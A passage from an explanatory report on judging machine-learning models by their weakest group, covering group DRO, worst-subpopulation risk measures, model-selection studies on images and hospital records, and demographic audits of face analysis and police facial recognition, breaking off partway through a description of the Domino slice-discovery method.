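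The tuning also relied on a kind of validation set that most developers lack. Sagawa and colleagues balanced theirs for Waterbirds so that it contained 133 waterbirds on land. A random split would have contained about 14, and an accuracy of 90% measured on 14 images has a standard error of eight points. In *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, Delzer and Bender (2026) left the spurious correlation in their validation data, as would normally happen, and found that the shortage of minority examples made both tuning and model selection unreliable.

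### When nobody has labelled the groups

The group labels don't have to be exact. Sagawa and colleagues repeated the CelebA experiment using labels for "wearing lipstick" instead of gender, together with four irrelevant attributes such as eyeglasses, which made 64 groups. Accuracy on the worst of the original four groups was 78.9%, compared with 86.7% with the correct labels and 37.8% for ordinary training.

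If the training images have no group labels, a developer can guess the groups from a model's mistakes. A method called Just Train Twice trains an ordinary model, then trains again with extra weight on the examples the first model got wrong. In *Project-Probe-Aggregate*, Zhu, Cui and colleagues (2025) measured how well this finds the worst group in Waterbirds. It flagged 79% of the group's training images, but only 24% of the images it flagged belonged to the group. Their own method first removes information about bird type from the image features, so that the first model has to rely on the background. With this method, 44% of the flagged images belonged to the group. They still used group labels in the validation data to select the final model.

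A third option is to drop the fixed list of groups and consider every subpopulation above a certain size. Li, Namkoong and Xia (2024), in *Evaluating Model Performance Under Worst-case Subpopulations*, let the developer choose a set of attributes Z, such as age and race, and a minimum share α. Their measure is the highest average loss in any subpopulation that is defined by Z and makes up at least α of the data. If μ(Z) is the expected loss for people with attributes Z, the worst such subpopulation consists of the people with the highest μ(Z), up to a share of α. The measure is therefore the average of μ(Z) over this worst tail, which finance calls the *conditional value at risk*:

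W(α) = min over t of { t + E[max(μ(Z) − t, 0)] / α }.

The best t is the cutoff where the worst tail begins. At α = 1 the tail includes everyone and W is the ordinary average. As α approaches zero, W approaches the worst case.

The customer-support grid from the first section shows the effect. Z is the type of request, and each of the four types makes up a quarter of all requests. The table gives W as the percentage of tasks that failed.

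| Minimum share α | System A | System B | System C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 13 | 15 | 21 |
| 50% | 23 | 21 | 21.5 |
| 25% or less | 40 | 28 | 22 |

A is best when α is above about 67%, B when it is between about 46% and 67%, and C when it is below about 46%. Setting α therefore partly serves the purpose of a floor, because it determines how much average performance the developer will give up for the weak cells.

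A developer who can't choose α can instead set the highest acceptable loss and find the smallest α for which every subpopulation of at least that size stays within the limit. Li, Namkoong and Xia call this α a *certificate of robustness*, and lower is better. If the highest acceptable failure rate is 25%, the certificate is about 45% for A and 32% for B. It is zero for C, because C fails no more than 22% of the time on any type of request.

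The certificate covers only subpopulations that Z can describe. If Z also records whether a refund involves a foreign currency, as in the earlier example, C's certificate worsens from zero to about 41% and B's becomes the best. Z can also be too detailed. If Z identified each request uniquely, and a system's result on each one never varied, A's worst 13% would be the requests it fails, with a failure rate of 100%.

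Since μ(Z) is unknown, Li, Namkoong and Xia estimate it by training a second model on part of the test data to predict the first model's loss. They use the second model to find the worst tail in the remaining data, then correct the estimate with the losses observed there. They use the measure to evaluate finished models because training on it does not scale to deep networks, which can overfit the training data.

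One of their examples compares four models that predict doses of the blood thinner warfarin for 4,788 patients. Linear regression did about as well as the more complex models, both on average and for subpopulations as small as 5%. But in the worst 5%, every model's error was up to six times its average. Someone ranking the models would therefore favour linear regression because it is the simplest, but someone applying a strict limit to worst-group error might reject all four.

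In the other example, the two criteria led to different choices. Four models classified land use in satellite images with about 60% accuracy. DenseNet IRM had the lowest average loss on images from before 2014, but a model based on CLIP, which learned from 400 million pairs of images and captions, had the lowest worst-case loss. On images from 2016 to 2018, the CLIP model was 56% accurate and DenseNet IRM was 51% accurate. On the African images from those years, the CLIP model was 38% accurate and DenseNet IRM was 31% accurate. These results support the worst-case choice, although a certificate calculated from old images doesn't guarantee performance on new ones.

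### Larger pretrained image models

ResNet50 and BERT are small by current standards, and better pretraining can provide some of the improvement in worst-group accuracy that group DRO does. In *A^2*, Rammohan, Ha and Vondrick (2026) trained simple linear classifiers on features from DINOv2, a family of pretrained image models. With ordinary training, worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was 72.7% for the smallest model and 92.8% for the largest, which has 1.1 billion parameters. The largest model matches the worst-group accuracy of group DRO with ResNet50, and its average accuracy is higher, at 97.8%.

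Group labels still helped on some other tests. Rammohan and colleagues used them to retrain the last layer on equal numbers of images from each group, a method called deep feature reweighting. For the largest model, this raised worst-group accuracy to 96.4% on Waterbirds and from 52.4% to 73.9% on a harder benchmark called Spawrious, but lowered it from 76.8% to 74.2% on a test with cats and dogs.

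The result also depends on the pretrained model the developer starts with. Zhu and colleagues trained linear classifiers on features from a large CLIP model. Ordinary training gave worst-group accuracies of 65.9% on Waterbirds and 28.3% on CelebA, and group DRO raised them to 90.8% and 88.3%. Average accuracy fell by 1.2 and 3.5 points. Both the gains and these drops are about as large as those from 2019.

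Group DRO also needs training data that contains some exceptions to the usual pattern. In *Birds of a Feather Flock Together* (2026), a CLIP model fine-tuned in the ordinary way had a worst-group accuracy of 73.9% when trained on the usual Waterbirds data, but only 18.7% when every training bird had its expected background. Group DRO can't help in that case because the groups it would need to give more weight are empty.

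Models that answer questions about images have the same weakness. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) tested several, including OpenAI's o4-mini, and found accuracy 31 to 50 points lower on images with a misleading cue than on images without one. Fine-tuning on many images with misleading cues improved accuracy on images with cues the models had not seen before. But as the share of these images in the training data rose, accuracy on images without misleading cues fell.

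### Speech and language models

Scale has helped less in text classification. In CivilComments, a dataset of online comments, mentions of a demographic group are correlated with toxicity. *UNMASK* (2026) reports that after ordinary training on this dataset, RoBERTa, a more strongly pretrained successor to BERT, had a worst-group accuracy of 55.7%, about three points below BERT. Retraining the last layer raised both models to about 72%. In *Group-robust Sample Reweighting for Subpopulation Shifts via Influence Functions* (2025), group DRO raised worst-group accuracy on the same dataset from 55.6% to 70.0%, while average accuracy fell from 92.1% to 89.9%.

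Group DRO's clearest failure is in speech recognition. In *CTC-DRO*, Bartelds, Nandi and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned two large pretrained speech models on several languages at once, treating each language as a group. Compared with ordinary training, group DRO increased the error rate of the worst language in 7 of 14 settings and the average error rate in all 14.

This happened because the losses were not comparable across languages. The usual loss in speech recognition is higher for longer recordings, and some languages remain harder than others however well the model is trained. Spanish had many long recordings, so group DRO gave it a large weight even though it was among the best-recognized languages. Taking the minimum over tests of unequal difficulty has the same problem, but here it also makes the model worse.

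Bartelds and colleagues compared groups on batches of similar total length, and increased each group's weight more slowly as that weight got larger. Their version had a lower worst-language error rate than both ordinary training and the original group DRO in all 14 settings, and the best average in 13. In one setting, the worst-language error rate was 66.9% with ordinary training, 105.4% with group DRO and 48.1% with the new version. The rate can exceed 100% because it also counts extra characters.

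Developers have also tried the idea when training language models on human preferences. A method called MaxMin-RLHF learns a separate model of each group's preferences, then trains the language model for the least satisfied group. *SharedRep-RLHF* (Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz, 2025) found that this method performs poorly when that group is a minority, which is often the reason for using such a method. The paper's alternative learns what the groups have in common, and it improved win rates by up to 20%. The shrinkage methods in the previous section borrow data from related cells in much the same way.

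In *Group Distributionally Robust Optimization-Driven Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning* (2026), Panaganti, Liang and colleagues applied group DRO to mathematical reasoning in Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters. They grouped problems by how often the model currently solved them, and regrouped them as it improved. For the largest model, the share of test problems solved in at least one of eight attempts rose from 62.0% to 67.6%. The average improved in this case, probably because much of ordinary training goes to problems the model can already solve. But the published scores are averages over whole benchmarks, so they don't show how much the model improved on the hardest problems.

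## Selecting trained classifiers by their weakest group

Group DRO changes how a model learns. A developer can also train models in the ordinary way and look at the weakest group only when choosing which one to keep, which is simpler and takes less compute. Two large studies tested this and got very different results. *Change is Hard* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) found that selecting by the worst class avoided heavy losses in the worst group. *A comparison of approaches to improve worst-case predictive model performance* (Pfohl, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) found that selecting by the worst group did very little for hospital patients. Both studies used small models, mostly ResNet50 and BERT in the first and networks with a few small layers in the second.

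### When to stop training

A network's accuracy changes during training, so developers usually test the network at intervals on validation data and keep the version with the best score. Yang and colleagues compared different scores for choosing that version. They ran 20 training methods, including group DRO and simple reweighting, on 12 datasets of photographs, text, chest X-rays and clinical notes. For each method, they tried 16 random combinations of settings, then retrained three times with the best combination. They trained more than 10,000 models in total.

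Their main results are for the case where nobody has labelled the groups. Without those labels, a developer can't calculate worst-group accuracy on the validation data, but can still calculate *worst-class accuracy*, where a class is one of the possible answers. In CelebA, this is the lower of the accuracy on blond people and the accuracy on everyone else, with men and women pooled.

Yang and colleagues compared each selection rule with an "oracle" that always keeps the version with the highest worst-group accuracy on the test data. No developer could use the oracle, since it needs the test results in advance. The last two columns below show how many points of worst-group accuracy each rule lost relative to the oracle. Label imbalance is the share of the most common answer minus the share of the rarest, in percentage points.

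| Dataset | Task | Label imbalance | Loss when selecting by worst-class accuracy | Loss when selecting by overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CheXpert | Illness on chest X-rays | 80 | 0.4 | 30.9 |
| MIMICNotes | Death, from clinical notes | 81 | 0.1 | 19.9 |
| CelebA | Blond hair | 70 | 5.0 | 18.6 |
| CivilComments | Toxic comments | 65 | 3.2 | 13.7 |
| MIMIC-CXR | Illness on chest X-rays | 20 | 0.9 | 5.1 |
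| MetaShift | Cats and dogs | 13 | 1.5 | 1.9 |
| Waterbirds | Waterbirds and landbirds | 54 | 0.8 | 7.2 |
| CXRMultisite | Pneumonia on chest X-rays | 97 | 6.9 | 8.2 |
| NICO++ | 60 kinds of object | 3 | 5.3 | 7.1 |
| Living17 | 17 kinds of living thing | 0 | 1.6 | 4.5 |
| MultiNLI | Relation between sentences | 0 | 1.9 | 3.7 |
| ImageNetBG | Nine kinds of object, backgrounds swapped | 0 | 0.7 | 0.9 |

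The first six rows show the main comparison in *Change is Hard*. On these datasets, selecting by worst-class accuracy lost 1.8 points on average, while selecting by overall accuracy lost 15.0. Selecting by the average accuracy over classes lost only 2.7. Over all 12 datasets, worst-class accuracy lost 2.4 points and overall accuracy lost 10.2, and worst-class accuracy was the best of 14 rules on 10 of the 12.

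The advantage varies widely around the average. Selecting by worst-class accuracy gave an advantage of more than 30 points on CheXpert but made almost no difference on MetaShift and ImageNetBG. The median advantage is only about 3.5 points. The advantage is also larger on the six datasets in the main comparison than on the other six, where the average losses are 2.9 and 5.3 points.

Most of the variation seems to come from label imbalance. The advantage exceeds ten points on four datasets, and in all four one answer is far more common than the other. Only about 10% of the CheXpert images have the rarer label, so a model that always gives the common answer is about 90% accurate. Selecting by overall accuracy does little to penalise that model, even though its worst-class accuracy is zero. So the rule may help more by screening out models that neglect a rare answer than by screening out models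 that neglect a minority group.

CXRMultisite is the exception, with the greatest imbalance but only a small advantage. Its creators arranged the data so that 90% of the pneumonia cases come from one hospital and 90% of the healthy patients from another. Worst-class accuracy pools the pneumonia cases from both hospitals, so it can be high even if a model misses most of those from the second hospital.

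### More cases found, more false alarms

The comparison with the oracle uses only worst-group accuracy. Yang and colleagues note that protecting weak groups can lower overall accuracy, and that some developers would reasonably prefer higher overall accuracy. They also found a strong negative correlation between worst-group accuracy and worst-case precision. For each answer a model can give, *precision* is the share of its predictions of that answer that are correct, and worst-case precision is the lowest of these shares.

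For example, suppose a model scores 1,000 patients, 100 of whom are ill, and flags everyone whose score is above a cutoff.

| Cutoff | Ill patients flagged | Healthy patients flagged | Overall accuracy | Worst-class accuracy | Precision of a flag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 50 | 10 | 94% | 50% | 83% |
| Low | 80 | 180 | 80% | 80% | 31% |

Selecting by worst-class accuracy gives the low cutoff, although the high one has better overall accuracy. The low cutoff may well be better if a flag leads to a cheap second test. If a flag leads to surgery, the 180 false alarms are a serious harm that is barely reflected in worst-class accuracy.

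Yang and colleagues describe a similar trade-off with calibration, meaning how closely a model's stated confidence matches how often it is right. Choosing the best-calibrated version lowered worst-group accuracy by 17.9 points on average, the most of any rule they tried. A developer who needs reliable confidence estimates and good results in the worst group therefore has to check both.

### Later tests with more groups

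*Stylized Meta-Album* tested selection by the worst group, using validation data with group labels. For each number of groups, it used ten versions of a texture dataset and five training runs on each. With 16 or more groups, selecting by the average of the three worst groups gave better worst-group test accuracy than selecting by the single worst. With 64 groups, even selecting by overall accuracy did slightly better than selecting by the single worst group. With that many groups, many settings had at least one group with accuracy at or near zero, so the lowest score could not distinguish a fairly good setting from a bad one.

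These results are consistent with Yang and colleagues' findings, because pooling the groups into a few classes makes the lowest score less noisy. But the results are evidence against extending the rule to a long list of small groups. Nearly all the datasets with labelled groups in *Change is Hard* have 16 groups or fewer.

Researchers have also continued to use group labels for selection. *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness* (2025) selects the version of each model with the best worst-group accuracy on labelled groups, even for methods that train without group labels. *Diverse Prototypical Ensembles Improve Robustness to Subpopulation Shift* (2025) reports results with and without group labels in the validation data, and its method does better with them. A developer without such labels will probably get somewhat lower worst-group accuracy than the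 published scores.

### Hospital patients

Pfohl and colleagues used the records of 212,140 patients admitted to Stanford's hospitals to predict at admission whether each patient would die in hospital, stay at least a week, or return within 30 days of discharge. They also predicted deaths using data from the first 48 hours of intensive care in two public databases, MIMIC-III (21,139 patients) and eICU (30,680 patients). They grouped patients by age, by sex, and by race and ethnicity, one attribute at a time.

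Their baseline was pooled training, in which one model learns from all patients and the developer keeps the version with the lowest average loss. They compared it with four alternatives:

- training a separate model for each group;
- balancing the training data so that every group contributes equally;
- ordinary training, with the settings and stopping point chosen by the worst group's result;
- five versions of DRO, also selected by the worst group's result.

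They tested every model on a quarter of the patients, using three measures. The first was the loss. The second was the *AUC*, the chance that a model predicts a higher risk for a random patient who died than for a random patient who survived. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. The third was calibration error, measured here as the average difference between the predicted risks and an estimate of the true ones.

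In predicting deaths among the Stanford patients, pooled training gave an AUC of 0.827 (95% interval 0.81 to 0.83) and a calibration error of 0.0027 (0.0012 to 0.0035). The AUC differed little between racial and ethnic groups, from 0.80 to 0.84. It differed more by age, from 0.89 for patients aged 30 to 44 to 0.73 for both the youngest group (18 to 29) and the oldest (75 to 89).

The alternatives rarely improved on this for any group. The table shows the main improvements in predicting deaths at Stanford. A negative change in calibration error is an improvement.

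| Approach | Patients | Measure | Change from pooled training (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced data | Black patients | Calibration error | −0.0035 (−0.0089 to −0.00048) |
| Separate models | Aged 18 to 29 | Calibration error | −0.0030 (−0.0052 to −0.00058) |
| Separate models | Aged 30 to 44 | Calibration error | −0.0027 (−0.0044 to −0.0016) |
| Selection by worst AUC | "Other" race or ethnicity | AUC | +0.013 (0.0025 to 0.027) |
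| Selection by worst AUC | Women | AUC | +0.0070 (0.00019 to 0.015) |
| Selection by worst AUC, age groups | All patients | AUC | +0.0067 (0.0012 to 0.016) |
| Selection by worst AUC, racial and ethnic groups | All patients | AUC | +0.0072 (0.0013 to 0.016) |
| DRO | Aged 75 to 89 | Calibration error | −0.0037 (−0.0057 to −0.00045) |

Selecting by the worst group's AUC therefore slightly improved the overall AUC but not the worst group's, which it was meant to improve. With patients grouped by sex, the overall AUC also rose by 0.0067, but the published interval of 0.0083 to 0.014 doesn't contain that estimate, so one of the figures must be a misprint.

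The same selection rule increased calibration error over all patients. Selecting by AUC can do this because AUC depends only on how the model ranks patients by risk. If a model doubled every patient's predicted risk, its AUC would stay the same, but a doctor who relied on the predictions would treat too many people.

DRO did no better than the simpler alternatives and usually did worse. When Pfohl and colleagues grouped patients by age, DRO increased loss and calibration error and lowered the AUC, particularly for younger patients. On the other four prediction tasks, pooled training was again the best approach for nearly every group.

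The few improvements may be partly due to chance. For deaths at Stanford alone, the study made six comparisons with pooled training, each on three measures for 13 groups, giving 234 results. If no approach made a real difference, about six of these would still look like improvements at the 95% level. The study lists about nine for individual groups. This check is rough because the results are not independent, but it gives little reason to prefer any one alternative.

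The evidence that performance did not improve is also weak for the smallest groups. Of the 24,638 Stanford patients aged 18 to 29, about 170 died, roughly 43 of them in the test data. The interval for their AUC runs from 0.64 to 0.80, so an improvement of several points could easily go unnoticed. Pfohl and colleagues had only 873 patients of that age from MIMIC-III, with about 12 deaths in the test data. The evidence is much stronger for women at Stanford, because the test data include nearly 500 deaths among them.

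### Two measures of a weak group

Worst-group selection failed on hospital records in the second study, but in the first it worked on similar records as well as on photographs. Selecting by worst-class accuracy instead of overall accuracy improved Yang and colleagues' result on MIMICNotes by nearly 20 points. That dataset comes from MIMIC-III, the same database as one of the second study's cohorts, and both teams used MIMIC-III data to predict deaths from the first 48 hours of care.

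The difference comes partly from what the two teams measured. Yang and colleagues defined groups by the outcome as well as the attribute, so one of their groups in MIMICNotes is women who died. Accuracy in that group depends heavily on the cutoff for predicting death. Pfohl and colleagues put women who died and women who survived in the same group, and none of their three measures uses a cutoff. In the invented example above, moving the cutoff raises worst-class accuracy from 50% to 80% but leaves the AUC unchanged, because the patients' ranking by predicted risk stays the same.

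The selection baselines also differed, since pooled training used average loss instead of accuracy, but this explains less of the disagreement. Yang and colleagues also tested selection by average loss, and it still lost 14.3 points of worst-group accuracy on MIMICNotes. So a model chosen much as the hospital baseline was can look poor on one measure and hard to improve on the other. No one has applied both sets of measures to the same trained models, so we can only infer how much of the disagreement comes from the difference in measures.

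A more recent study of chest X-rays, *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI*, fits this explanation. It used an algorithm to search for weak subgroups instead of starting from recorded attributes. Accuracy differed significantly from that of the other patients in 8 of 17 subgroups, and ranged from 61% to 92%. Only one subgroup in all the experiments had a significant difference in AUC, but that difference was large (0.188). The discovered subgroups also had wider gaps than the usual demographic ones. Pfohl and colleagues acknowledge that grouping by one attribute at a time could have hidden such subgroups.

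### Avoidable and unavoidable weakness

The studies may also differ because the groups were weak for different reasons. A weakness is *avoidable* if another model trained on the same data could do better on that group. Shortcuts are the standard example, since a bird classifier that relies on the background could have relied on the bird. A weakness is *unavoidable*, for a given dataset, if the group has too few examples to learn from or if the recorded information doesn't determine the outcome. For example, two patients with identical records can have different outcomes, so no selection rule can find a model that reliably predicts both from those records.

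Yang and colleagues tested part of this explanation. They sorted their datasets by the main difference between the training and test data, then retrained only the last layer of each network on balanced data. Worst-group accuracy rose by 8.1 points where the main problem was a spurious correlation, and by 11.9 points where it was a rare class. The networks had evidently learned useful features, but the last layer was using them badly. Where the problem was a rare attribute, such as an uncommon background, retraining the last layer made no difference, although balancing the data used to train the earlier layers raised accuracy by 1.1 points. Where the test data contained attributes absent from training, nothing they tried helped.

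This supports the distinction but doesn't prove it, because the 12 datasets also differ in size, subject and number of classes. Pfohl and colleagues kept the records fixed and tested whether changes in training and selection would help, but they did not test why the changes failed. They suggest collecting more data from the weak groups, or new information that makes the outcome easier to predict, but they tried neither.

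Other evidence suggests that new information can help. *Access to care improves EHR reliability and clinical risk prediction model performance* (2024) used data on 134,513 Americans to predict type 2 diabetes. The model's sensitivity, the share of true cases it detected, was 9.4 points lower for people who had delayed or limited their care because of cost or other obstacles. This weakness was unavoidable with medical records alone, but adding conditions that patients reported themselves raised sensitivity for people with less access to care by 11.2 points.

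More examples can also help, but a developer has to decide which groups to collect them from. *Guiding Data Allocation for Robust Subpopulation Generalization* (2026) bases this decision on average accuracy across groups, with each group weighted equally. Collecting data in the directions chosen this way also improved worst-group accuracy, so an average can be a good guide to improving the minimum.

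The hospital results show the limits of changing the training objective, but a different type of model might still have improved results for every group. Pfohl and colleagues compared neural networks and, for separate groups, logistic regression. *Subgroup Robustness Grows On Trees* (2022) found that tree-based models, which split data by a series of simple questions, were a strong baseline for weak groups in tabular data, often as good as specialized robust training. It did not identify the cause, but suggested that these models are better overall on such data.

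### Measuring the room for improvement

A developer needs an estimate of the best possible result to separate the two kinds of weakness. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Discrimination* (2023) calculates the highest accuracy any classifier could reach under a fairness requirement, then measures how far real classifiers fall short. Given enough data, the best existing fairness methods came close to this limit. The remaining weakness comes from the data, so choosing another training method can't remove it.

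Even the average loss mixes the two kinds. In the Stanford data, 4.1% of patients aged 75 to 89 died, compared with 0.6% of those aged 30 to 44. A model that predicted its age group's death rate for every patient would have a loss of about 0.17 for the older group and 0.04 for the younger. The older group therefore looks over four times worse even when the model uses no other information about patients. One version of DRO in the hospital study subtracts this baseline from each group's loss. It did the least damage of the five versions when patients were grouped by age, though it still did not generally beat pooled training.

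*Maximin Relative Improvement* (2026) goes further and scores each group by how much of its possible improvement a model has achieved:

(r₀(g) − R(g)) / (r₀(g) − r*(g)).

Here R(g) is the model's average loss in group g, r₀(g) is a baseline loss, and r*(g) is the lowest loss achievable for that group. The rule applies worst-cell ranking to these scores. Suppose one group's loss could fall from 0.20 to 0.10 and is now 0.18, while another's could fall from 0.60 to 0.20 and is now 0.36. The first has achieved 20% of its possible improvement and the second 60%, so the rule gives priority to the first. A rule based on the raw loss, or on the distance from the lowest achievable loss, would give priority to the second. The score is less reliable for groups with almost no room to improve, because the denominator is so small that a slight error in estimating r*(g) can change the score greatly.

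A less demanding check is to train a separate model for the weak group, as Pfohl and colleagues did. If the separate model does better on new data, the shared model's weakness is at least partly avoidable. If it does worse, the result is largely inconclusive, because the separate model also had less data to learn from. The developer can then train on a quarter, a half and all of the group's data. If results are still improving when all the data is used, more data will probably help. If they have levelled off, new information or a different type of model is more likely to help.

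Fixing an avoidable weakness for one group can still make another group worse. In *Confidence-Based Model Selection*, Chen, Lee and colleagues (2023) point out that shortcuts often help with majority groups, so models that ignore them tend to lose accuracy there. They keep models that use shortcuts as well as models that ignore them, and for each cluster of similar inputs they use whichever is more confident on average. On four datasets, the average shortfall across groups was 2 to 5% lower with this method than with robust models alone or other ways of combining models. The method needs no group labels, but it depends on confidence being a good guide to accuracy, which may not hold for unfamiliar inputs.

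The cause of a weakness matters less when applying a minimum score than when ranking candidates. If every candidate has an AUC of about 0.73 for patients over 75, ranking the candidates by that group mostly rewards luck, and the developer might as well use the average. But 0.73 may still be too low to guide those patients' treatment. In that case, a minimum based on what doctors need would rightly reject every candidate for that use, even if the available records can't produce a better model.

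## Face analysis audits and the choice of groups

A worst-cell rule can protect a group only if the group has its own cell. The hospital study in the previous section grouped patients by one attribute at a time, so it could have missed a weakness that affected only older Black women, for example. The best-known case of such a weakness is in commercial face analysis. *Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018) tested products from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company behind Face++ that label a photographed face as male or female.

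### Four groups of parliamentarians

Existing test sets contained few women with darker skin. In IJB-A, a US government benchmark, 4.4% of the people were women with darker skin and 59.4% were men with lighter skin. Buolamwini and Gebru therefore collected official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament from Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden, where women hold a large share of the seats. A dermatologist assigned each face to one of six skin types on the Fitzpatrick scale, which doctors use to judge the risk of skin cancer. Buolamwini and Gebru merged the three lighter types into one group and the three darker types into another, because a label based on a photograph can easily be one type off.

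Dividing people by both skin type and gender gave four groups of roughly 270 to 390 people each. The table shows the percentage of faces that each product mislabelled in 2017.

| Group | Microsoft | Face++ | IBM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 6.3 | 10.0 | 12.1 |
| Women | 10.7 | 21.3 | 20.3 |
| Men | 2.6 | 0.7 | 5.6 |
| Darker skin | 12.9 | 16.5 | 22.4 |
| Lighter skin | 0.7 | 4.7 | 3.2 |
| Darker-skinned women | 20.8 | 34.5 | 34.7 |
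| Darker-skinned men | 6.0 | 0.7 | 12.0 |
| Lighter-skinned women | 1.7 | 6.0 | 7.1 |
| Lighter-skinned men | 0.0 | 0.8 | 0.3 |

If a developer requires 85% accuracy, Microsoft's system passes overall (93.7%) and for women (89.3%), men (97.4%), people with darker skin (87.1%) and people with lighter skin (99.3%). It fails only when the tester combines gender and skin tone, because its accuracy on darker-skinned women is 79.2%.

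Grouping results by a single attribute can also mislead readers about where a model fails. Face++ mislabelled more than a third of darker-skinned women but only 0.7% of darker-skinned men, about the same as for lighter-skinned men. Its overall error rate of 16.5% for darker-skinned faces could therefore be mistaken for a general difficulty with dark skin.

Crossing the attributes changes whether any of the products looks good enough to use, but not which one wins, since Microsoft has both the best total and the best result in its worst cell. Face++ and IBM are practically tied in their worst cells, with a difference of 0.2 points, or less than one face. A developer choosing between those two might as well use the total.

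The total error also depends on each group's share of the test set. If the four groups had the same shares as in IJB-A and kept the error rates in the table, Microsoft's total error would be 2.2% instead of 6.3%, and IBM's would be 5.1% instead of 12.1%.

Even if the African portraits were of lower quality than the European ones, that is unlikely to explain the whole gap. Buolamwini and Gebru checked this with the 437 South African portraits, which were fairly uniform and included people with lighter skin. Microsoft's product mislabelled 23.8% of the darker-skinned women in this set and nobody else, although the comparison is a little weak because only about 27 of the portraits show lighter-skinned women. Skin colour itself may not be the cause either. Buolamwini and Gebru suggest that it may go together with facial shapes or ways of presenting gender that were rare in the products' training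 data.

### What changed after the audit

Raji and Buolamwini (2019), in *Actionable Auditing*, repeated the test in August 2018, after all three companies had released new versions. Error rates for darker-skinned women had fallen by 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points, and overall error rates by 5.7 to 8.3 points. Because these women made up 21.3% of the test, the drop in their error rates alone lowered the overall rates by 3.8 to 6.5 points. Error rates for lighter-skinned men did not rise. The companies could therefore improve the worst result without giving up average performance, presumably because the weakness was avoidable in the sense of the previous section.

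Raji and Buolamwini also tested two companies that the first audit had left out. Amazon's overall error rate was 8.7% and Kairos's was 6.6%, but their error rates for darker-skinned women were 31.4% and 22.5%. This suggests that being named in the audit pushed the other three companies to improve. The comparison is imperfect, though, because nobody had tested Amazon and Kairos in 2017.

The result for a group also depends on which cases the tester counts. IBM published an error rate of 3.5% for darker-skinned women on its own version of the test, while the follow-up audit measured 17.0%. IBM had counted only the results in which its software was at least 99% confident.

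### How NIST reports differences now

Guessing gender is a different task from face recognition, which decides whether two photographs show the same person. A *false positive* matches two different people, and a *false negative* fails to match two photographs of one person. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2019) found that false positive rates often differed between groups by a factor of 10 to over 100, while false negative rates often differed by a factor of less than 3. It also noted that when algorithms searched a whole database, the most equitable ones were among the most accurate. A developer choosing among those algorithms might well have chosen the same one whether judging by worst result or by average.

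NIST's *FRTE Demographics* page now lists differences between demographic groups for each algorithm that compares two photographs. For false positives, it divides people into 50 groups by five regions of birth, five age ranges and two sexes. It compares people only with others in the same group, since an algorithm is more likely to confuse two people of similar age and origin than two random people. NIST sets each algorithm's match threshold to give the same overall rate of 3 false matches per 100,000 comparisons. The table gives the lowest and highest rates in any group, the ratio between them, and the ratio of the highest rate to two kinds of mean.

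The ratio of the worst group's error rate to the mean depends on which mean is used. Suppose four groups have 1, 1, 1 and 16 false matches per million comparisons. The arithmetic mean is 4.75, so the worst group's rate is 3.4 times the mean. With four groups this ratio can't exceed 4, however bad the worst group is, because the worst group also raises the mean. The geometric mean, which is the fourth root of the four rates multiplied together, is 2, so the worst group's rate is 8 times that mean. ISO/IEC (2024), the international standard for measuring such differences, includes the ratio to the geometric mean too.

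NIST's table breaks down false negatives only by region of birth. If an algorithm often fails to recognise older women from one region, the regional figure hides this, much as Microsoft's results for all women partly hid its errors on darker-skinned women. Singal (2026), in *NIST FRTE 1:1 update shows shifting leaders, persistent demographic disparities*, reports that large demographic differences remained in the September 2026 results even as the leading algorithms changed.

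### The worst group can change with the threshold

The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) reports results by demographic subgroup for the software that UK police use to search photographs of people in custody. The laboratory photographed 401 volunteers and searched for them among about 180,000 custody images, first with each volunteer's own reference photograph in the database and then without it. In the second search, any match was a false positive.

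At a match threshold of 0.8, 3.8% of searches for women and 5.5% of searches for Black people produced a false positive. The rate was 9.9% for Black women, 0.4% for Black men and 0.1% for white women. A stricter threshold removes these errors but loses correct matches, as the percentages below show.

| Threshold | False positives, everyone | False positives, Black women | Correct matches, everyone | Correct matches, Black men |
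|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 32.6 | 71.6 | 99.8 | 99.9 |
| 0.75 | 13.1 | 38.5 | 99.5 | 99.5 |
| 0.80 | 2.7 | 9.9 | 99.0 | 98.9 |
| 0.85 | 0.2 | 1.2 | 97.4 | 95.3 |
| 0.90 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 91.9 | 83.0 |

At a threshold of 0.8, the worst result is the false positive rate for Black women. At 0.9, no group has any false positives, but the software misses 17% of the Black men it should find and only 1% of the Asian men. A tester who looked at only one kind of error would therefore choose a threshold that does badly on the other. Only 0.85 would meet a requirement of at most 2% false positives and at least 95% correct matches in every group.

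The police faced this choice in practice. Wilding and Boffey report in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* that police chiefs raised the threshold after learning of the problem in September 2024, but reversed the decision a month later because forces complained of fewer leads. The share of searches that returned a possible match had fallen from 56% to 14%. The drop was much larger than in the laboratory's test, perhaps because security camera images are poorer than the volunteers' photographs. The figures don't show how many of the lost matches were correct.

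The police have not disclosed the threshold they use. But according to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025), the software finds the right person in over 99% of searches at the operational setting. In the laboratory's test, it reached that rate only with a threshold of about 0.8 or lower, or with none. The Home Office has bought a replacement algorithm that it says can run without significant differences between groups. Trained staff must check every match before anyone acts on it.

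### Groups nobody thought to label

Buolamwini and Gebru found the weakness because they suspected it and had the faces labelled for skin type. They did not label age, and parliaments contain few people under 25. In the police test, the false positive rate at a threshold of 0.8 was 5.2% for people aged 21 to 29 but 0.1% for people over 41.

Crossing every attribute that might matter isn't practical. Ten attributes with two values each make 1,024 cells, so the 1,270 parliamentarians would average little more than one person per cell. *Slice discovery* is an alternative in which an algorithm searches for groups of inputs on which a model makes unusually many errors. Domino, a method that Sabri Eyuboglu, Maya Varma and colleagues at Stanford published in 2022, works in four steps:

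1. A model trained on pairs of images and captions, such as CLIP, turns each test image into a list of numbers called an embedding. Images with similar content get similar embeddings.
2. A clustering algorithm groups the images by three things at once: their embeddings, their correct labels and the tested model's predictions. The images in a cluster therefore tend to look alike and to produce the same kind of error.
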